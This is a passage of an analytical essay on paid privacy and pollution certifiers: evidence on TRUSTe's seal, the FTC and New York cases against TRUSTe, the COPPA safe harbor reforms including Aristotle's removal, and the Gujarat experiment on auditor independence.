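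TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, while BBBOnLine had about three dozen rules on privacy policies and practices. BBBOnLine also required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Companies that install spyware tend to collect complaints, so this requirement could keep them out even though no BBBOnLine rule mentioned spyware. This is a selection effect, and we can't tell from Edelman's data whether BBBOnLine made any site safer.

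BBBOnLine's careful entry checks for its privacy seal were slow and led to a backlog. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it closed the program to new applicants soon after he completed a draft. BBBOnLine also ran a reliability seal with some 50,000 members, whom it checked less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members. In September 2007 TRUSTe, the laxer certifier, announced an offer for "displaced" members of the BBB privacy program, according to its *Press Releases* (2007).

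### Whether SiteAdvisor measured what the seal promised

TRUSTe promised that a site had a proper privacy policy and followed it, but a site could do both and still send its registrants hundreds of emails a week. One of Edelman's examples, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partner offers. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, and an address that testers gave it received 485 different emails in a week.

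Edelman's defence is that users read the seal more broadly than that. This is reasonable if the question is whether a shopper should trust the seal. But it doesn't show that the 50 TRUSTe clients with bad ratings broke TRUSTe's rules, so their certificates weren't necessarily false.

The evidence on privacy itself is thinner but points the same way. Edelman cites a 2002 comparison of 200 sites, in which Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection than other sites' did. He also describes Gratis Internet, which sold the names, addresses and phone numbers of 7.2 million users although its policy said it wouldn't. TRUSTe had investigated the company in 2004 after complaints and cleared it.

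Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. The company gained from a study that treated its ratings as the truth and made a better-known rival source of trust look bad. But he didn't produce the ratings, and SiteAdvisor's robots ran the same tests on half a million sites. If the ratings were too harsh, as TRUSTe suggested, they would have raised the figures for certified and uncertified sites alike. The BBBOnLine result is also evidence against bias, because ratings biased against sites with seals should have hurt BBBOnLine's members as well.

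### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe responded when Edelman first posted the study in September 2006, calling its process rigorous (TRUSTe, 2006). It wrote that, on average, 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that all certified sites had to change their "policies, practices or websites" first.

The second figure is a claim that certification changes companies. Carolyn Hodge, who defended TRUSTe in a comment below the post, said that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies and TRUSTe's was to make companies change. Edelman compared certified sites with others at a single point in time, so his result and TRUSTe's can both be true. Suppose 1,050 sites apply, and SiteAdvisor would rate 90 of them untrustworthy. TRUSTe rejects 126 applicants (12%), including 20 of the bad sites, and gets another 20 bad sites to reform. It then has 924 members, 50 of them bad, as Edelman found, even though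 it has rejected or improved 40 bad sites. The members still do worse than average because the applicants were so much worse to begin with.

Neither side had ratings from before certification, so Edelman's numbers are not enough to establish whether TRUSTe changed anything that mattered. There is some reason to think it did not. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict most of what SiteAdvisor tested, so a site could make every change TRUSTe asked for and keep its spyware.

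The 100% figure also counts rewording a policy the same as ceasing to sell data. Until 2008, according to the FTC's *Complaint* (2015), TRUSTe required clients to state in their privacy policies that it was an independent non-profit. Hardly any applicant would have had that sentence already, so this requirement alone could make the claim true. The 12% rejection rate is reassuring only if TRUSTe rejected the right applicants, and it gave no reasons for its refusals.

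TRUSTe also disputed the examples. It said that Maxmoolah and Direct Revenue, a maker of advertising software that installed itself without consent, had left the program, and that a third site, FunWebProducts, had appeared on the member list through a database error and had never held a certificate. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that six near-identical sites from FunWebProducts' owner were also on the list. The database error hardly affects his result. Even if all seven of those sites were among the 50 bad ones, removing them leaves 43 of 917, or 4.7%. TRUSTe would have needed about 28 such errors among the 50 to bring its members' rate down to the general rate.

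The two sides also disagreed about enforcement. TRUSTe said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued the company. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints in the published Watchdog reports since January 2003, none of which had led TRUSTe to require a change, revoke a certificate or audit a site in person. Some of those complaints were surely trivial, but it would be surprising if all of them were. He also cites a count of two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years.

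TRUSTe does not seem to have lost business over the study, as it should have if the need to protect their reputation keeps certifiers honest. It had 1,554 certified sites in early 2006 and, by Xconomy's count, 1,800 clients in late 2009. Clients bought the seal to increase sales, and they could measure its effect by showing it to some visitors and hiding it from others. As long as the seal increased sales, an academic paper gave them little reason to leave.

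### The FTC's case over missed reviews

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over two charges of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. According to the complaint, it skipped the annual review in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The notice for public comment, the FTC's *True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc., Doing Business as TRUSTe, Inc* (2014), instead reports skipped reviews for almost 1,000 companies since June 1997. The two counts may be compatible, since one company can miss several reviews, but the starting dates conflict. The complaint is the formal charge, and its figure matches the FTC's announcement.

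With 1,500 to 1,800 clients a year, TRUSTe had promised about 11,000 reviews over those seven years, so it skipped perhaps one in ten, which is a serious lapse. The FTC did not accuse any client of mishandling data during a missed year, and it did not examine how good the completed reviews were.

The second charge is more informative about those reviews, though it may look like a technicality. After TRUSTe became a for-profit company, some clients' privacy policies continued to call it a non-profit, in a few cases until autumn 2013. One commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented on this charge because the description had been true when TRUSTe supplied it and TRUSTe had asked clients to update it. But by her account, TRUSTe typically asked for the correction during a review and then recertified the client whether or not it complied. The reviewer had found a false statement in the document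 under review and could have withheld the seal until the client made this quick correction.

TRUSTe settled without admitting or denying the charges. Babel said the company regretted not living up to "our own standards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015) required TRUSTe to pay $200,000, which the FTC treated as improper gains. This was at most $200 for each skipped review, while TRUSTe had charged some clients thousands of dollars a year. The order took effect in March 2015 and runs until at least 2035.

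The order barred TRUSTe from misstating how it reviewed clients, how often it did so, its corporate status and who belonged to its programs. Each later violation could cost TRUSTe up to $16,000. The order did not require TRUSTe to check websites more thoroughly. TRUSTe could have stopped annual reviews of its ordinary website clients without breaking this part of the order, as long as it said so openly.

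The order set extra requirements for children's services. For ten years TRUSTe had to give the FTC sworn annual statements about how many new children's seals it had awarded and how it assessed members, and it had to keep detailed records of assessments, complaints and discipline. These duties went beyond what the COPPA Rule required of other programs, but they covered only about 20 of TRUSTe's more than 1,000 certification clients. The order also left the FTC dependent on TRUSTe's own account of its work, with no independent recheck of any site.

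### New York's case over children's sites

Five months after the order took effect, New York's attorney general began investigating TRUSTe's children's program. The inquiry arose from illegal tracking on the sites of two former members, Hasbro and the gaming platform Roblox, according to IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program*. TRUSTe settled in April 2017 for $100,000. According to the law firm Hunton (2017), the attorney general described it as the first enforcement action against a privacy compliance company over children's privacy.

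TRUSTe advertised its scanner, which could detect third-party trackers, to children's sites. According to the settlement, as quoted in the Center for Digital Democracy and Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood's *Comment and Request for Investigation* (2017), TRUSTe failed to scan most or all of the children's pages on some clients' sites. When scans did find trackers, it gave some clients lists that omitted most or all of them but presented the lists as complete. It also certified sites despite information that third parties there were collecting children's data illegally, and it was late with at least one annual review, of Roblox. InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017) adds that TRUSTe accepted without checking clients' claims that their trackers were legal.

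The quoted allegation is that TRUSTe failed to scan most or all of the children's pages on some clients' sites, although Hunton's summary makes the failure sound as if it covered most or all of TRUSTe's 32 children's clients. The allegations are still worse than the FTC's, because they concern reviews that TRUSTe did carry out. They also weaken the excuse that clients hid their tracking from TRUSTe, since in some cases TRUSTe knew about trackers and never told the client, who might have removed them.

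The settlement required TRUSTe to review each children's client every year, make clients assess their own data collection, and train its assessors regularly. The annual review was already a condition of running a COPPA program. Babel wrote in *A Children's Privacy Certification Program for Protecting Kids' Privacy*, from TrustArc (TRUSTe's new name from 2017), that most of the measures were already in place, including a team set up in early 2016 to analyse scan results.

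The two advocacy groups argued that TRUSTe had broken its FTC order by misrepresenting its checks. They asked the FTC to investigate and to suspend the children's program in the meantime. Their case depends on when the failures happened. They point out that New York investigated while the order was in force, but Babel says the inquiry focused on the period before March 2015. The passages the groups quote do not give dates for the conduct.

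In July 2017 the FTC (2017) voted 2-0 to approve TRUSTe's revised program, which requires members to assess each year what third parties collect from children on their sites. The assessment might prompt a developer to examine its software kits for the first time. But it is also another statement from a client, and TRUSTe had been accepting such statements without checking them, so its value depends on whether anyone compares the answers with a scan.

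## The FTC's removal of Aristotle and the 2025 rule changes

TRUSTe kept its approval as a COPPA certifier through both settlements. After the first, James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media asked the FTC to revoke it. The FTC replied in March 2015 that the power to revoke approval was important to the program's integrity, but it did not use that power against TRUSTe. By then the safe harbor was 15 years old, and the FTC had never removed a certifier.

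### Chopra's case against paid certifiers

Chopra (2019) recounted that exchange in *Prepared Remarks of Federal Trade Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, delivered at a conference Steyer hosted. He objected to the client-pays model and to letting companies shop around for a lenient certifier. He cited banks that moved to regulators eager for their fees and for-profit universities that shopped around for accreditors. He was most worried about programs run for profit, although he accepted that the COPPA programs were helping companies improve.

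Chopra and his office's technologist, Erie Meyer, found few complaints and little discipline in one recent year of the programs' confidential reports to the FTC. They also looked for ways a parent could complain and sometimes had trouble finding any. But Chopra did not compare for-profit programs with the others, so his findings don't show that profit was the problem.

The 2018 app tests allow a rough comparison between non-profit and for-profit programs. CARU and ESRB belong to non-profit organizations, and 2 of their 109 tested apps (1.8%) sent out location or contact data without consent. PRIVO, kidSAFE and TRUSTe are businesses, and 21 of their 123 apps (17%) did so. Chopra would expect a gap in this direction, and it is large. But 34% of the non-profits' apps sent data unencrypted, about the same as the businesses' 33%. CARU and ESRB also exist partly to protect the reputations of the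 advertising and video game industries, which may have made them stricter regardless of their non-profit status. TRUSTe was also still a non-profit when it began skipping reviews.

Chopra wanted the FTC to publish more documents about the programs and to show that it was willing to revoke approvals. He said that without hard data showing that private policing works, Congress should rely on penalties that several different enforcers can seek.

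### How Miniclip's false claim lasted four years

Miniclip, the game developer that CARU had expelled, offered more than 1,000 games and belonged to the Chinese technology group Tencent. It had joined CARU's program in 2009, and after its expulsion in 2015 it kept claiming membership on its website and in the privacy policy for its Facebook games, according to the FTC. By 2018 CARU was publishing a list of its members, so anyone could have checked the claim against it, but apparently nobody did, or nobody acted on it. The FTC may not have been able to spot the false claim from its own files either, because, as Public Knowledge points out, programs did not have to name violators in their annual reports.

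The lack of a fine has a legal explanation. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Report to Congress on COPPA Staffing, Enforcement and Remedies* (2022) notes that the agency cannot penalise ordinary deception, which was the only charge against Miniclip. The FTC could have sought a penalty for violations of COPPA itself, but by the time it announced the case in May 2020, the five-year limit had expired or nearly expired for anything Miniclip did before its expulsion. Under the settlement, Miniclip could be fined up to $43,280 per violation for future false claims.

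In response, Fraser told IAPP, CARU would now routinely check whether expelled companies still mentioned the program. She welcomed more FTC oversight but was wary of naming companies in reports, because advocacy groups already examine safe harbor members closely. Her concern is reasonable, since joining gives critics a reason to look at a company they might otherwise overlook. But if programs keep expulsions secret, a company like Miniclip can be expelled without harm to its reputation.

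In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra Regarding Miniclip and the COPPA Safe Harbors*, Chopra (2020) supported the settlement and proposed that the FTC regularly review each program and vote on whether to renew its approval, which at the time did not expire. He also proposed that the FTC publish figures on complaints and discipline, restrict the consulting that certifiers' affiliates sold to members, obtain disciplinary records promptly, and remove programs that failed to supervise their members.

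### Aristotle leaves the program

Aristotle International mainly sold data and email lists to political campaigns. The FTC approved its COPPA program in 2012 by a 4-0 vote. In early 2021 the agency warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members well enough to know whether they followed its guidelines. The FTC found Aristotle's answer inadequate, and staff told the company they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, before the commissioners voted. The FTC announced the removal in August and called it the first since the COPPA Rule took effect two decades earlier.

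Aristotle's chief executive, John Phillips, described ending the program as a business decision. He said in MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program* that only "two or three small clients" had used the service in recent years and that the company had decided to wind it down, which FTC staff had also recommended. He added that the staff had never suggested Aristotle was intentionally ignoring the COPPA standards. Both accounts can be true, because a company with two or three clients has little reason to spend money defending its program or to spend much on monitoring.

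Because Aristotle withdrew, the commissioners never ruled on its conduct. The FTC did not say in its announcement whether Aristotle had skipped reviews, done them badly or failed to keep records. Other certifiers learned that the agency might act against poor monitoring, but not how much monitoring would satisfy it.

PRIVO said it had warned the FTC, when Aristotle first applied, that certification could not simply reuse technology built for other purposes. Aristotle had planned to check ages against voter registration records. PRIVO had an interest in attributing the failure to something specific to Aristotle, since senators were then considering whether the whole safe harbor worked. The FTC's stated concern was that Aristotle did not supervise its members, a problem any certifier could have.

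Aristotle's members lost their favorable treatment and were then in the same position as any uncertified company. They still had to obey COPPA, and they could apply to another program. The FTC did not name them or accuse them of violations, and its announcement mentions no penalty for them or for Aristotle. The 2018 study found only one app with an Aristotle certificate, so it can't be used to judge the members.

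Aristotle's removal is weak evidence that the FTC would remove a larger certifier. If Phillips's count is right, at most three small companies lost safe harbor protection. Removing PRIVO would affect hundreds of websites and apps, including some from well-known brands. TRUSTe, which had more children's clients than Aristotle and a much worse public record, remained in the program.

Samuel Levine, then the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, promised to look closely at the remaining six programs. He said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the programs that supervise them. In January 2022, members of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2022) sent written questions about the programs and quoted Chopra's proposals. But the FTC had few people for the job. By its own account, the 8 to 10 staff who oversaw the programs also investigated companies,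 reviewed the Rule, ran workshops and answered questions from parents. Over the five years to May 2022, the FTC had 80 COPPA investigations open and announced 11 cases, of which only Miniclip's was about the safe harbor.

### What the amended Rule requires of certifiers

The FTC had started reviewing the COPPA Rule in July 2019, a few months after Chopra's speech. It received more than 175,000 comments, proposed amendments in January 2024 and published the final version on April 22, 2025. The amendments took effect that June, and most companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply. The certifiers had earlier deadlines for several of their duties.

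By July 21, 2025, each program had to publish a list of its members and of every website or online service it had certified, and it must update the list every six months. The FTC first proposed listing only the companies, but ESRB warned that parents would then assume everything a listed company made was certified. FTC (2025) therefore requires programs to list individual services and to say so if they have certified an app for one operating system but not another. The lists leave out products still under review, as kidSAFE had asked. Such a list in 2019 would have shown whether PRIVO's certificate covered Disney's YouTube channels or only its websites.

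A fuller annual report to the FTC has been compulsory since October 22, 2025. It must name every member, every approved service and every company that has left during the year. It must also include:

- a description of the certifier's business model, including other services it sells to members
- copies of the complaints it has received about members breaking its guidelines
- a description of each disciplinary action and of how the certifier decides when to discipline a member

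Some of the 2025 changes build on existing practice. The FTC's template for the reports already asked about business models and discipline, and *Foghorn Whistle Blows*, a guide from CARU's parent organization, BBB National Programs, describes the annual reporting duties as "slightly revised". The requirement to name departing members matters most. If CARU expelled a member today, as it did Miniclip, the FTC should know within about a year, leaving time to seek penalties. The duty to send in complaints does less, because a certifier need only forward those it receives.

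ESRB also argued that companies would avoid the programs if certifiers had to report every small fault that a member quickly fixed. In response, the FTC clarified that certifiers need not report corrective action that falls short of formal discipline. This is a reasonable way to keep members cooperative, but certifiers say that such fixes are their main achievement. The annual report will still summarise the results of assessments, but it need not show how many faults a program found and got members to fix.

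Every three years, each program must also describe to the FTC the technology and methods it uses to assess members, which could settle the dispute about questionnaires. In 2021 PRIVO said that it recorded the data its members' services sent, compared the recipients with its own library of outside companies, and produced a report at least twice a year for several hundred services. If another certifier relies on questionnaires, the FTC's staff can now compare the two methods.

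However, the Rule does not require certifiers to use the better method, which is to run each app and inspect its traffic. A commenter asked for minimum technical benchmarks, and the FTC declined because technology changes. It expects its staff to raise concerns if a certifier's tools are inadequate. A fixed list of tools would go out of date, but the FTC could have required this method without naming any tool.

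The FTC doesn't seem to expect much detail either. In its *Supplemental Supporting Statement for Final Rule Amendments* (2025), staff estimate that these technical reports will take seven programs (the existing six and one possible newcomer) a combined 21 hours a year, or about nine hours per report. Staff allow another 50 hours a year per program for the additions to the annual report and 10 for the public list.

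The amendments also require the yearly review of each member to cover data security. kidSAFE said this went beyond the programs' competence and would force them to raise their fees, and ESRB objected that it would turn them into security auditors. The FTC answered that COPPA had always required companies to keep children's data secure and that small companies would be cheaper to review. CARU said it had been checking security for over 20 years. If kidSAFE was right, some earlier certificates covered a security requirement that the certifier could not properly assess.

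### Requests the FTC turned down

Public Knowledge wanted the programs' assessments of their members made public, so that parents could see which programs were strictest and companies would have a reason to join those. The FTC refused, partly because the assessments may contain trade secrets. It also feared that certifiers would look less hard for problems, or stop recommending improvements, if the assessments were public. The second reason is better, because a developer is less likely to be open with a reviewer whose notes will appear online.

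Secrecy still makes some certificates impossible to interpret. In March 2022 CARU, which also examines companies outside its program, found that the children's smartwatch maker TickTalk had violated COPPA. TickTalk agreed to make corrections, and four months later a different certifier, iKeepSafe, certified it. TickTalk may have fixed its faults, or iKeepSafe may have been easier to satisfy. Publishing totals for each program would show how often each certifier finds faults and gets them fixed without exposing any company's secrets, though it would not settle individual cases like this one. Chopra had asked for similar figures on complaints and discipline.

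The TickTalk case comes from *COPPA Rule Review* (2024), a submission by the consumer group Truth in Advertising. The group wanted certifiers to check the platform a product runs on as well as the product, or disclose that they hadn't. Its main example was Walmart Universe of Play, a game that CARU certified in December 2022 and that ran on the online platform Roblox. To play, a child had to open a Roblox account by entering a full birth date and accepting the terms of use. Truth in Advertising says Roblox did not get a parent's verifiable consent for this. CARU had not reviewed Roblox itself and relied on kidSAFE's certificate for the platform. CARU disputed the criticism, but Walmart's game later became private, and in May 2023 CARU announced its own privacy concerns about Roblox.

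Through a records request, Truth in Advertising learned that the FTC had received nearly 1,300 consumer complaints about Roblox by March 2022, many of them about children's privacy. Parents were evidently willing to complain to the government, so if a certifier has received no complaints, the reason may be only that parents don't know it exists.

The FTC acknowledged the proposal to check platforms but did not explain why it left that proposal out. Checking all of Roblox for every small game would be wasteful, so relying on another certifier's work is sensible if that work is good. Telling parents about this reliance would have taken almost no effort. The new lists show that CARU certified a particular game, but they don't have to show that someone else checked the platform.

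Public Knowledge also asked for a single design for all COPPA seals. kidSAFE, for example, had three nearly identical seals, and only one of them indicated COPPA compliance. The amendments address this problem through the public lists and do not change the seals.

The FTC asked directly about certifiers' conflicts of interest and received few answers. Truth in Advertising and Public Knowledge both criticised certifiers' dependence on members' fees, but neither proposed limits on fees or consulting. One commenter objected to certifiers selling compliance advice to the companies they assess, and another thought the conflict was inherent because every program wants more members. ESRB denied that the conflict was inherent and pointed to the FTC's "robust" oversight. CARU said it charged members only for the review and did not make them buy anything else.

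The FTC concluded that fuller reports would let it monitor the programs and that it needed no further rules on conflicts. Four years earlier, Levine had called the same funding arrangement a clear conflict of interest. Reports can show that a certifier sells consulting, but they don't reduce its incentive to please the client. PRIVO still advertises consulting, parental-consent tools and certification together, so it could assess a service that uses PRIVO's tools and follows PRIVO's advice. A complete ban on consulting could do harm, because explaining how to fix a fault is probably the most useful thing a certifier does. The FTC could instead have barred certifiers from charging separately for that help, or from certifying products that use the certifier's own tools.

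Measured against Chopra's five proposals, the FTC has done more to inform itself than to change the certifiers' incentives.

| Chopra's proposal in 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular reviews and votes to renew approval | No renewal vote, but a technical report every three years |
| Public figures on complaints and discipline | Only the FTC receives them |
| Limits on paid consulting | No limits, but certifiers must describe their other services to the FTC |
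| Prompt delivery of disciplinary records | A description of each action in the annual report |
| Removal of programs that fail to supervise | Aristotle withdrew in 2021 under threat of revocation |

### What outsiders can now find out

Anyone can now check a company's claim to be certified against the program's list. PRIVO's *COPPA Safe Harbor Program* page, for instance, links to a list of all its certified members. But Miniclip's claim went unchallenged even though CARU published a list, so the new lists will help expose false claims only if someone compares them with what companies say. Programs update their lists every six months, so an expelled company may stay listed for months. When a name disappears, the public cannot tell whether the company was expelled or just stopped paying, because only the FTC learns who left and whether the program disciplined them.

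Researchers gain more from complete lists than parents do. Reyes and colleagues could not know how many certified apps their web search had missed. With the lists, researchers could compare each certified app with an uncertified one of similar size and type. They could also replace Fraser's guess about the programs' share of the market by counting the companies on all six lists and dividing by 6,140, the FTC's estimate of the number of operators subject to the Rule.

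The lists could also show whether certification changes how apps behave. A research team could test many uncertified children's apps every six months, wait for some of them to appear on a list, and compare their behaviour before and after with that of similar apps that never joined. The sample would have to be large. If future members leaked location or contact data at the 2018 average of 4.8%, 100 new members would include only about five leaking apps, too few to detect anything but a very large improvement. Counting all apparent COPPA violations would work better, since 57% of the apps in the 2018 study had at least one.

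The FTC says the confidentiality protections of the FTC Act apply to the programs' annual and three-yearly reports. An outsider can find out which apps a program has certified, but still can't find out how the program checked them, what it found or how many complaints it received.

The lists and reports have not yet led to any publicly known action against a certifier. Each program should have filed at least one of the fuller annual reports by December 2026, but the FTC's safe harbor page, as of December 5, 2026, lists 20 recent cases, none of them against a certifier. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the agency kept pursuing companies for alleged COPPA violations while the new duties were coming into force. The FTC may have raised problems with certifiers in private, as it did with Aristotle, whose withdrawal it announced two months after it happened, but parents and other certifiers would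 not know what those problems were.

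## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

The FTC kept the client-pays model for children's privacy without testing an alternative. Economists had tested one about 15 years earlier, on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 industrial plants, changed who hired and paid the auditors there, and left the rest unchanged. Because the plants were chosen at random, later differences between the two groups should be due to the new system.

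### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat produces 19% of India's registered manufacturing output with about 5% of its people, and it has three of the country's five most polluted rivers. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, oversees some 20,000 plants and can order them to close or have their electricity cut off. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that inspections were failing and added private audits. A plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor then sent a yearly report to the plant and the regulator.

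The court saw the conflict of interest and tried to limit it. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work.

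Many auditors can't have taken all the readings at the prices they charged. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored them, but lost.

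### Four changes at once

The experiment covered the audit years 2009 and 2010 in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Plants in both groups had to submit audits, so the study compares two ways of organizing audits and does not show what auditing achieves compared with none. At the 233 plants in the treatment group, the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
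- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks.

The researchers scored each auditor by subtracting the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading, then dividing by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. The standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average, so dividing by it puts all pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the results for water and for air separately, then averaged those two numbers. An auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks scored 0, and one whose readings were all one standard deviation too low scored −1. The most accurate half of the auditors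 earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

This fee was nearly twice the going rate. But the average fee had risen by only 21,000 rupees, and an auditor who had been inventing readings would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly.

### What the back-checks found

At the plants that still chose their own auditors, 93% of the audit readings for suspended particulates (mostly soot and dust) were within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Of all readings at these plants, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit.

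That clustering looks suspicious, but plants might spend just enough on filters to meet the limit, or the regulator might have set the limit where most plants already were. To check the auditors' readings, the researchers had the engineering colleges retest a sample of plants in both groups near the end of the second year, soon after the auditors' visits. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods. Auditors did not know that anyone might recheck the control plants.

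Only 19% of the colleges' particulate readings at control plants fell in the narrow band, and 59% were over the limit. The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had. An auditor bribed to hide pollution would have no reason to make a clean plant look worse, so many auditors seem to have simply written down a number a little below the limit.

Emissions vary from day to day, so a mismatch at one plant proves little. But honest errors should be too high about as often as too low, while the auditors' errors mostly favored the plants. The regression results for all eight pollutants together imply roughly these figures:

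| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The gap, which is the study's measure of false reports of compliance, shrank by 81%. Of the readings a regulator would see reported as within the limit, at least 34% were really over it under the old system (28.8 of 84.5), and at least 8% under the new one.

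The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Around 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and adjusting for the kinds of plants that did submit lowers the fall from 23 points to 19. The researchers also chose control plants for back-checks mainly because their auditors worked in the treatment group too, so the 29-point gap may not apply to every auditor in the state. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, so some may have switched on their filters just for the auditor. But that can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because plants facing honest auditors had more reason to do it.

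Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Because the firms were the same, the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones or from differences in training or qualifications.

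### Which plants cut their pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.211 standard deviations lower in the treatment group.

Biochemical oxygen demand measures how much oxygen the organic waste in a plant's water will use up in a river. The legal limit is 30 milligrams per litre. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere, back-check readings averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.211 standard deviations would lower that average by about 43 milligrams per litre, to 148, which is still about five times the limit.

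Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The estimated effect is close to zero for the lower three quarters of the pollution range, and the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. A likely reason is that the regulator reserved severe penalties mostly for plants far over the limit, so plants slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

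The evidence for cleaner plants is weaker than the evidence for more honest auditors. It rests on 1,439 readings, because the researchers left out plants that were also in a separate trial of extra inspections. Given the margin of error, the drop in pollution could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. Air pollution hardly changed. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.114. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also high. Their argument is good, but the size of the effect still depends a lot on a few plants.

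The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water was $7,300. The benefit estimate relies on rough assumptions about the harm pollution does, and the cost estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Would paying auditors differently be enough?

The experiment can't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still picks the auditor, auditors can compete for work by being lenient. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover laboratory tests. Without back-checks, an auditor can take the higher fee, skip the work and accept a payment from the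 plant as well.

There is some evidence on individual parts of the treatment, but none of it comes from random assignment. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution levels that treatment auditors reported rose by 0.257 standard deviations relative to existing trends. The new pay may explain the rise, but all treatment auditors got it at once, so something else that changed that season could be responsible. Back-checks also seem to have made auditors more accurate at control plants after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients, presumably because the auditors realized that these plants were no longer exempt.

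India has since written random assignment into national rules. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued Environment Audit Rules under which auditors "shall" be matched to projects at random. Another clause still lets an auditor take on work assigned by the project's owner, and it is unclear how the two fit together. The rules leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. A central agency is to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include back-checks. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented mandatory third-party audits as a way to curb illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. If owners end up paying their assigned auditors directly and nobody rechecks the readings, India's version of the reform will be one that the Gujarat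 experiment did not test.

The experiment also did not test whether auditors would stay honest in the long run. Two years may be too short for plants to find ways around the new system, and back-checkers could eventually collude with the auditors they check.

### Twice the inspections, slightly more compliance

If audits are unreliable, a regulator could send its own inspectors more often. The same four economists tested this in the trial whose plants they had left out of the pollution results. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate at half of a larger group of 960 plants. Most of the 960 either did not have to submit audits under the private system tested in the first trial or belonged to that trial's control group. The extra inspections went to plants at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

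Random inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit the ones it expected to pollute most ten times. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the regulator was willing to punish. Using a model fitted to the trial's data, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections at plants the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

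The regulator sometimes pursued a plant persistently. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) follows one plant that got a closure order in January 2009, four months after an inspection. It installed new equipment, got a second closure order in May, changed its production process and got permission to operate again in late June. But at control plants the regulator took no further action in 83% of the rounds in which it could have acted. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which inspections belonged to the trial, so they weren't singling out the extra ones to ignore. The researchers also sent some plants letters reminding them of the limits, with no significant effect.

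For certification, this means that more checking does little when the findings have no consequences. A plant polluting at 1.3 times the limit did not have to act on anything a second visit found. But random checks did work on auditors in the first trial, where any reading might be one of the 20% that were repeated and, from the second year, a bad match cost them money. A regulator could sensibly recheck its auditors at random and use their honest reports to decide which plants to inspect itself. That might have helped a good deal in Gujarat, where the 2018 study found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted.

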